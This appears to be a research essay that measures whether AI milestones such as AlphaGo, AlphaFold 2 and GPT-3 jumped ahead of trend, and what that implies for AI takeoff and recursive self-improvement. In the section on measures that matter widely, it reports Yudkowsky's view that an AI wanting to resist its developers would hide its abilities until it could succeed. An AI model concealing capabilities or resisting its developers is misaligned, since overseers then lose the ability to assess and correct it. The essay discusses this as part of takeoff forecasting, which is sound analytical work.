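He also wanted to adjust for data, since DeepMind had collected many games from the KGS server and nobody knew how much AlphaGo depended on them. AlphaGo Zero largely answered that question in 2017 by becoming stronger than AlphaGo without any human games. It instead generated its own data by playing against itself, which takes a lot of computing power.

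Paul Christiano gave the same explanation in his 2021 conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said rapid progress was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". The first AlphaGo was a prototype, but it had taken far more engineering than any earlier Go program, so he wasn't surprised that it won.

### Adjusting for hardware

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated what extra computing power is worth in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount every time computing power grew tenfold. In Go the amount was 246 Elo points, so

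points from hardware = 246 × log10(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,215 points above Crazy Stone. It had 38 times as many processors, plus 176 graphics cards, which run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. Its computing power was therefore well over 38 times Crazy Stone's, though nobody has a reliable figure. The table shows how much of the lead remains after adjusting for several possible ratios of computing power.

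| Computing power, AlphaGo ÷ Crazy Stone | Points from hardware | Points left | Years at 200 points a year | Years at 100 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 387 | 828 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 492 | 723 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 738 | 477 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 984 | 231 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The usual adjustment for hardware, shown in the fourth column, reduces the lead from 6.1 years to between one and four. But the old rate of 200 points a year came partly from faster computers, so if we remove the effect of hardware from AlphaGo's gain, we should remove it from the earlier progress too. Grace's data suggest that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess. If the same was true of Go, better programming alone had been adding about 100 points a year, the rate used in the last column. On that basis, the adjustment makes AlphaGo look less sudden only if it had more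 than about 300 times as much computing power as Crazy Stone.

The larger the share of past progress that came from hardware, the more surprising AlphaGo's programming is. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs. If the same share applied to Go, everything other than computing power would account for only 24 points a year, and AlphaGo would be about 20 years ahead even if it had 1,000 times the computing power.

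That 88% is probably too high. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. Because both rose together for decades, a statistical fit could easily attribute to computing power some gains that came from other improvements made over the same period. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue beat him, so better programming must have mattered a great deal.

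So hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo unless its hardware advantage was enormous. The rest came from new ideas and engineering, which the larger team could also explain. That is plausible, but there is no equivalent of the 246-point rule for estimating the effect of adding fifteen researchers.

### The computing power used in training

The calculation above covers the computing power that a program uses while it plays, not the power used to train it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates training compute for more than 100 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every six months or so afterwards. In late 2015 a second group of systems appeared, starting with AlphaGo, that used much more computing power for training. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies' budgets made this possible.

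"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" puts the gap in training compute between large-scale models and other models at 10 to 100 times in its abstract and at 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, that full range is 1.6 to 4.7 years of ordinary growth. This is similar to the 2.5 to 6.1 years by which the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo was ahead, at 200 Elo points a year, as one would expect if a jump in spending caused the jump in strength. But the researchers picked the large-scale models by eye, then checked their choice with a statistical threshold, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

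AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were outliers even among the large systems. In a 2024 update of that study, Epoch AI left both out of its main trend for the largest systems. Most of their training computation went into simulating games, and including them made growth in training computation look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero by a factor of about 300. GPT-3's training used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's by the older estimate, but about 480 times as much by the current one. The new figure probably counts only the computation that adjusted the network's weights and leaves out the simulated games. That makes AlphaGo Zero easier to compare with an image classifier, whose training images already exist. But DeepMind had to pay for the simulated games too, so the older way of counting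 is better for judging how much effort went into Go.

Even by the new figures, AlphaGo's training used an unusual amount of computation for a game-playing program. The version that beat Fan Hui used about 5,500 times as much as the largest earlier game-playing program on the list, a poker program from 2014, but only 1.3 times as much as the largest earlier system of any kind, a Google language model.

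### The other milestones

The table makes the same comparison for four more systems, using Epoch AI's current figures. The unit is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations.

| System | Training computation | Largest earlier system in the same field | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 0.47 | 0.60 (Google image network, 2012) | 0.8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 380 | 0.069 (poker program, 2014) | 5,500 |
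| AlphaFold, 2018 | 100 | 0.58 (DeepLoc, which predicts where in a cell a protein goes, 2017) | 170 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 3,000 | 100 (AlphaFold) | 30 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 310,000 | 110,000 (Google's chatbot Meena, 2020) | 3 |

AlexNet is the clearest counterexample. Its small university team, with two consumer graphics cards, used less computation than Google had used for an image network a few months earlier. All the teams in the contest had the same training images, so data can't explain its lead either. Researchers had neglected the method, convolutional networks. A jump can therefore happen without a rich sponsor if researchers have neglected an idea that is inexpensive to try.

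Academic groups had competed in CASP since 1994, so protein structure prediction was not a neglected problem. Progress had also sped up by 2016, two years before DeepMind entered, so DeepMind's money can't have caused the speedup. But that money may explain much of AlphaFold 2's lead over the other teams. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 6.7 more GDT points. Training AlphaFold 2 took 30 times as much computation as training AlphaFold, which would add about 10 points at that rate. AlphaFold 2 scored 27 points higher than AlphaFold on the hardest targets, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the new design. This estimate is rough, because a rate fitted to earlier programs may not apply to a very different one.

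GPT-3 fits better, although the increase in spending was spread over several companies. It used about 160 times as much computation as GPT-2, which had come out 15 months earlier. In between, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all trained language models larger than GPT-2. According to Epoch AI, the computation used for the largest AI systems of all kinds grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020. GPT-3 was at most eleven weeks ahead of that trend. If the previous record was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, GPT-3 was about two weeks behind.

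Language models were small compared with other AI systems in 2017, but they grew faster than the rest and caught up in about 2020. Computing power had been neglected in language modelling, but several companies closed the gap gradually. This would explain why progress on the Penn Treebank sped up after 2018 without a large jump.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation, saw a closer parallel in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he observed that they had repeated AlphaGo Zero's pattern, in which a simple, general design with a great deal of computing power beats more specialised programs. Yudkowsky had suggested in the post that if others could not copy AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had chips that other groups could not get, or because DeepMind had expertise that they lacked. Either advantage could put one company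 ahead, and money can buy both chips and expertise.

The recent gains of reasoning models in mathematics probably fit this pattern too, but companies don't publish what they spend on training models for mathematics. Several companies were working on the problem at once, so the gains look more like the result of investment across the field than of a single company pulling ahead.

Deep Blue should be a good test of whether sudden investment produces a discontinuity, because IBM built it specifically to beat Garry Kasparov. It had 480 specialised chess processors and examined 200 million positions a second. Its engineers planned the hardware by assuming that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues later found. But Deep Blue never had a rating on the Swedish list, so its lead over ordinary chess programs is uncertain.

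### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' historical trends provide some broader evidence. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend across 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend across the 22 others. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Features aren't the main purpose of a product, so engineers usually have little reason to push them to the limit. When somebody does want an extreme value, there may be a lot of room to go further.

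The steamship Great Eastern, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, it was built because Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its holds were apparently never full, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians more than to destroy targets. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

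However, the 16 trends overlap. The Great Eastern counts in two measures of ship size, and the early pyramids count in several measures of height. In addition, 19 discontinuities in the two warship trends disappear if one extrapolates warship size along the hyperbola it roughly followed. Without those 19, the average for product features falls from 4.6 to about 3.4, which is still nearly five times the average for the other trends.

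Nuclear weapons are the best historical example of a surge in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Explosive power per weight jumped, but explosive power per dollar did not clearly jump, as one would expect if money bought the advance. But the project also used a recently discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work. Spending the same sum on chemical explosives could not have produced a similar jump.

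Competition doesn't always prevent jumps either. Shipping lines had competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing for about eighty years, and several teams were preparing to fly across for a newspaper's large prize, yet the first non-stop flight still made the record jump. This happened because an aeroplane needed enough range to make the crossing, not because people had neglected speed.

### Whether valuable technologies can be neglected

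Go has little economic value, which helps explain why few people had funded work on Go programs. Jumps may therefore be smaller in technologies that can make money, because many companies will already be investing in them.

The objection is that people can also overlook valuable opportunities. After the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to lay another that worked, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts, invested a lot of his own money and kept raising more. Yudkowsky made a similar argument from financial markets in 2021. He had read about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande weeks before share prices fell sharply. He argued that if professional traders react late to public news, one can't assume that investors will fund a new technology as soon as it becomes promising.

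An industry can also spend heavily on one approach and neglect a better one. This is most likely if the better approach earns nothing until it is nearly finished. AlexNet shows that competing teams can overlook a strong method. But convolutional networks had already set records on smaller image tests in 2011, so the field missed the signs that they worked for only about a year.

Christiano replied that a new invention usually doesn't matter much at first. People invest more in it as it becomes more useful, and by the time it is important it has become an industry, where sudden leaps are rare. He saw the atomic bomb as the extreme case among past technologies. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of per cent of munitions spending, so the country could afford to try something very expensive, which few organisations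 can ever do.

The growth of language models supports his view. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the largest ones grew much faster than fivefold a year until 2020, when they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds and growth slowed to about that rate. Spending can easily rise a hundredfold when it starts small, but this is much harder once the leading companies are already spending as much as they can. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* puts annual AI spending at 25 times that of the Manhattan Project, though spread over many efforts.

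This reply works best for expensive advances and less well for cheap ideas like AlexNet's, which a small group can try at any time. More researchers make it more likely that somebody will try such an idea early, but a large budget doesn't guarantee it.

### Data that could settle the question

Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less often when more people are working directly on them. Answering this would require the best result for each year, the number of people involved, the computing power they used (including for failed experiments) and the money they spent. If neglect is the main cause of jumps, their size should depend on how much effort had increased, and most jumps should disappear after adjusting for that increase. If heavily funded trends jump just as often as neglected ones, the explanation is wrong. The trends would have to come from a list compiled without jumps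 in mind.

For AI programs, researchers could also run old and new versions on the same range of hardware. Brundage thought the best test of AlphaGo was to compare it with Facebook's program on equal machines, but Facebook had taken its program offline after DeepMind's announcement. He also wanted regular forecasts of how fast a field will progress at different levels of staff, data and hardware. With such a forecast for Go from 2014, researchers could have compared AlphaGo with what a team of 20 using Google's computers was expected to achieve by 2016.

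## What the measured jumps imply for AI takeoff

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how abrupt it would be. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano later defended the gradual view with a testable prediction. He expects world economic output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A four-year doubling would require 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano gave an abrupt takeoff about one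 chance in three.

People who cite AlphaGo in this debate may mean that AI performance can jump, that it can jump on a widely important measure, or that a jump can give one developer a decisive lead. A single project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world only if all three were true. The milestones give good evidence that performance can jump, but much less evidence for the other two claims.

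### What AlphaGo says about new algorithms

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson had doubted that an AI's overall design, or architecture, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each subject and special components made by many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better without it. Yudkowsky was also impressed by the speed of its progress. Most of his case for an abrupt takeoff had relied on AI improving itself, but people at DeepMind had produced a similar-looking burst by improving and simplifying a Go program. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his word for an explosive rise in ability. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against its speed.

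The ratings support Yudkowsky on speed. Between October 2015 and October 2017, DeepMind's program gained about 16 years' worth of progress at the old rate. The evidence is less clear on Hanson's ecology of companies. DeepMind gained over 600 Elo points from residual networks, a published design that Microsoft researchers had developed for recognising images. That fits Hanson's view, but residual networks contain no knowledge of Go, so they are also an example of the general design that Yudkowsky thought would matter.

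Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like efficient sorting or linear regression. Computer science has produced many of these, and most real problems still need complicated combinations of them, so finding another is little evidence on whether some last tool will be enough for general intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he accepted that AlphaGo was "a lump" that doesn't fit a picture of all teams progressing equally at all times, but he thought it fit the lumpiness of computing over the previous 70 years. He added that people who had worked in AI for a long time could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most tasks. A Go program sees the whole board, knows the rules exactly and can easily play millions of practice games.

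Hanson cares about lumpiness because it determines how much warning people would get. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average, the figure he used as an example. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is half a per cent in any year and almost 10% over the next twenty years. If it takes four such breakthroughs in sequence, each taking 50 years on average, the chance that all four come within twenty years is less than one in a thousand, and the early ones would serve as warnings. The same arithmetic applies to shorter periods.

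The objection that Go is narrow was stronger in 2017 than it is now. GPT-3 and the reasoning models can each do many kinds of task, so a general design has gone much further than one would expect from Hanson's argument. But progress was also smoothest for these general programs. o1-preview was less than two years ahead of trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whichever baseline one uses. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, which pulled furthest ahead of their rivals, could each do only one kind of task.

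### Innovations and industries

Christiano thinks small "innovations", among which he counts AlphaGo, can improve in jumps until investment turns them into industries with steady progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects far fewer jumps like AlphaGo if AI attracts trillions of dollars. In 2021, deep learning already seemed to him to be making this change. Prototypes such as AlexNet had changed people's views very quickly, while later ideas increasingly improved performance only about as much as a modestly larger model would.

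The record since then mostly supports his view. As spending grew, thirteen reasoning models in a row set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each landed close to a straight line. However, GPT-6 Astra was probably about three years ahead of the trend on problems it had to solve without writing out its reasoning. That measure is narrower and the estimate is uncertain, but neither the model nor its field was neglected, as the industry was already enormous by then.

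His rule also depends on how one defines a field. Computer vision was fairly crowded in 2012, but work on convolutional networks was not, so AlexNet can count for or against the rule. Anyone defining the field afterward can always make it narrow enough to include only the winner. Christiano answers that a new approach to an important problem usually starts out worse than the old one. People notice it and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can track both and see the change coming. In computer vision, an observer would have had about a year's warning, because convolutional networks set records on small images in 2011.

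In the same conversations, Christiano conceded that if AI that improves AI behaved like AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast. At AlphaGo's pace, about 16 years of ordinary AI progress would happen in two years. He thought such cases were rare, especially for technologies that many people care about.

### Whether AlphaGo meets AI Impacts' condition

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, said in 2018 that it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if it found at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a metric that people had already worked on. Such a finding would raise that expectation by more than the change in the base rate, because it would also suggest that the many people who expect jumps in AI had good reasons that the group had failed to find.

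AlphaGo meets the condition about earlier effort, since programmers had worked on Go for three decades and sponsors had offered prizes, though the programmers were few and had little money. It does not clearly meet the condition about size, because a single version was ten years ahead only if we assume a slow past rate of progress and use the later date for its rivals' ratings. AlphaFold 2 is a better example of a heavily studied problem. Its lead was under three years if the trend starts after the field sped up, and over twenty if it starts before.

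So the condition is probably not met, though AlphaGo is close enough that a reasonable person could disagree. None of the eight measures (chess, Go, image recognition, speech recognition, translation, protein structure, the Penn Treebank and the Epoch Capabilities Index) shows a clear substantial discontinuity. If half of all AI measures contained one, the chance of finding none in eight would be 0.4%. If one in ten did, the chance would be 43%. The record is therefore strong evidence that such jumps are not common in AI, but very weak evidence against occasional ones. The eight measures are also not independent, since deep learning affected all of them, and several cover only a few years.

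### Jumps on measures that matter widely

Most of the milestones concern measures that matter to few people outside a specialty. Google Translate is the main exception, because the public used it. Its switch to neural networks amounted to about four years of progress, but researchers had built up that improvement in the laboratory over the two years before Google released it. AlphaFold 2 mattered a great deal to biologists. No milestone produced a visible jump in economic output.

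AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer jumps in value for money than in technical performance. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and the best guns now reach 100. Manufacturers will spend up to a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the price rises along with the usefulness, so value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they jumped in energy per weight but not obviously in energy per dollar. AI Impacts doesn't know how well the argument holds in general.

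AlphaFold 2 fits this argument less well. Biologists got accurate structures for almost nothing, because DeepMind paid for the work and gave the result away. The argument also assumes that developers know where the valuable threshold is, and nobody knew that for GPT-3.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect economic output to give any warning of a takeoff. Astral Codex Ten gives two of his reasons. Governments can delay the use of helpful AI for years, as they have with self-driving cars, while a dangerous AI would not wait for permission. And an AI that wanted to resist its developers would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed. If he is right, the smooth trends measured here are weak evidence for a smooth takeoff, because the theory of a sudden takeoff predicts them too.

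### Whether a jump gives a lasting lead

In the three cases below, developers' leads over their rivals lasted far fewer years than the number by which their results beat the trend. DeepMind's Go program was more than ten years ahead of trend by late 2017, yet within a few years anyone could download a program that beat every professional. Other groups matched AlphaFold 2 in about two years, and AlphaFold 3 in less. Several companies make the leading language models, and they have traded places on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

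Rivals caught up in Go and in protein structure largely because DeepMind explained how its programs worked. A developer who kept the method secret might hold a lead for longer, but the milestones can't show how much longer, since all of them became public. None of these leads helped the leader stay ahead. A better Go program, for example, does not help DeepMind's engineers write the next one. AI Impacts thinks a decisive advantage for one party arguably requires a large discontinuity, which it defines in that context as a single advance worth more than about ten years of past progress. The milestones are that large only under some choices of metric and baseline.

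### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would test their disagreement. Yudkowsky named several things he found unlikely before the end of the world, such as the economy doubling in four years or anyone spending $10 trillion to train one AI, but none of these would be resolved soon. In November 2021 they found a smaller question, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school students.

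*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have the technical ability by the end of 2025. Gold was the easier target because it sometimes requires solving only four of the six problems, and some kinds of problem suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that a specialised program might have scored 35 points out of 42 in 2015 without being close to solving the hardest problem.

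One can score such forecasts in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasters' probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits. Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and facts about society limit a takeoff more than steady scaling of models does. Those figures imply that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't.

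On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. According to Wei's account, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei stressed that the method was not specific to mathematics. Google reported a gold-medal result the same month. Each model solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest.

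Deciding whether this counted took some time. Christiano had said on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, a more precise condition than the ability existing by the end of the year. According to a comment under his post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

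Yudkowsky's forecast was better by one bit. Taken literally, that would double the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's, but Christiano had already agreed that observers needn't update that much, since he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours. Christiano had also said that a gold without the hardest problem would move him by less than the full 20 percentage points.

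The gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad is better evidence about how fast AI progresses than about whether it jumps. Christiano pointed out in advance that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, that little money had gone into proving theorems by machine, and that the task had little economic value, so a win would be weak evidence about progress in crowded or valuable fields. An AI had also reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before gold. The generality of OpenAI's method is more interesting for takeoff, because it suggests that ability in a new area can come from improving a general model.

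### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI did not do the research behind any of the milestones. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, but people designed the network and the training method. The abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2008 depends on AI taking over that work, so direct evidence about AI doing research is more relevant to it than AlphaGo is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out when such a loop would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. It calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Its model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when an AI system of a given ability takes less computation to train. By one measure, based on the computation needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

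Higher efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy ideas first. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find improvements. Economists measure such effects as *elasticities*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

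direct effect of efficiency on new improvements + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.6 and the loop through AI adds 0.2, for a total of 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, research then adds 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as much efficiency per year as before. It would have to add twice as much to keep the same percentage growth rate, so that rate falls by 13% with each doubling. If the loop adds 0.5 instead, the total is 1.1, research adds 2.14 times as much, and the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling. Every doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of nine months, roughly the average since 2019, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about 11 years. With a total of 1.5, it does so after about two and a half years. Real progress would reach some limit first, but efficiency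 could still rise a lot before then.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity and 9% to a gain of about 2.4 times. On these estimates, the smaller gain is not enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the actual figure has been rising lately.

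Shortages of good judgement and computing power could weaken the loop as AI improves. AI may do some parts of research well but lack the judgement to choose good experiments, so progress would still be limited by people. Laboratories also spend much of their computing power on experiments, and smarter AI can't replace all of those experiments. Even if the loop stays strong, AI could get better at optimising AI benchmarks without improving as much at tasks that matter elsewhere in the economy.

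The companies' own assessments are cautious too. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and the judgement covers only that model. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This suggests a real speed-up, but the estimate doesn't identify the cause, and more staff or computing power could account for some of it.

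In 2018, AI Impacts doubted that feedback loops would cause a fast AI takeoff, because such loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. The group said it would take the argument for a fast takeoff more seriously if models based on measured quantities predicted very fast growth. The first such estimates don't predict it yet, but they are close enough to the threshold that a modest change in the numbers would put them over it.

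### Fast progress without a jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what happens near that threshold. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky, in Astral Codex Ten's account, compares the situation to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. It dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, and grows without limit if each leads to 1.001.

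The model above contains such a threshold, but crossing it need not look dramatic. A generation of neutrons in a reactor lasts a small fraction of a second, so a thousand generations pass almost at once, whereas a generation of AI models takes months to produce. With a total elasticity of 0.99 or 1.01, growth would look almost the same for years, even though progress would eventually diverge. An abrupt takeoff would require the total to be well above 1 or the generations to become much shorter.

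Either could happen without any discontinuity in the underlying progress. People outside the laboratories would still see jumps, because they see new models only when companies release them. If companies released a model every six months and research ran 21 times as fast as before, each new model would be ten years ahead of the old trend, enough to count as a substantial discontinuity.

METR's time horizons illustrate what a smooth but faster trend would mean. The table assumes steady exponential growth and shows how much longer the leader's tasks are than those of a rival six months behind, and how long models take to go from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a month (167 working hours).

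| Doubling time | Leader's task length ÷ rival's | From 12-hour tasks to one-month tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9 | 2 years |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.1 | 11 months |
| 20 days (hypothetical) | about 550 | 11 weeks |

The rival is six months behind in every row, and no model jumps ahead of its trend. At the pace since 2019, a six-month lead is a commercial advantage. If the doubling time were 20 days, the same lead might be decisive, which is the outcome people usually associate with a discontinuity.

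The time people have to respond shrinks in the same way. The main practical argument for preferring a gradual takeoff is that people could test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, learn from their failures and persuade governments to act. Two years might be enough for some of that, but eleven weeks would be less time than OpenFold's developers or Baker's group needed to rebuild AlphaFold 2 with DeepMind's published work to guide them.
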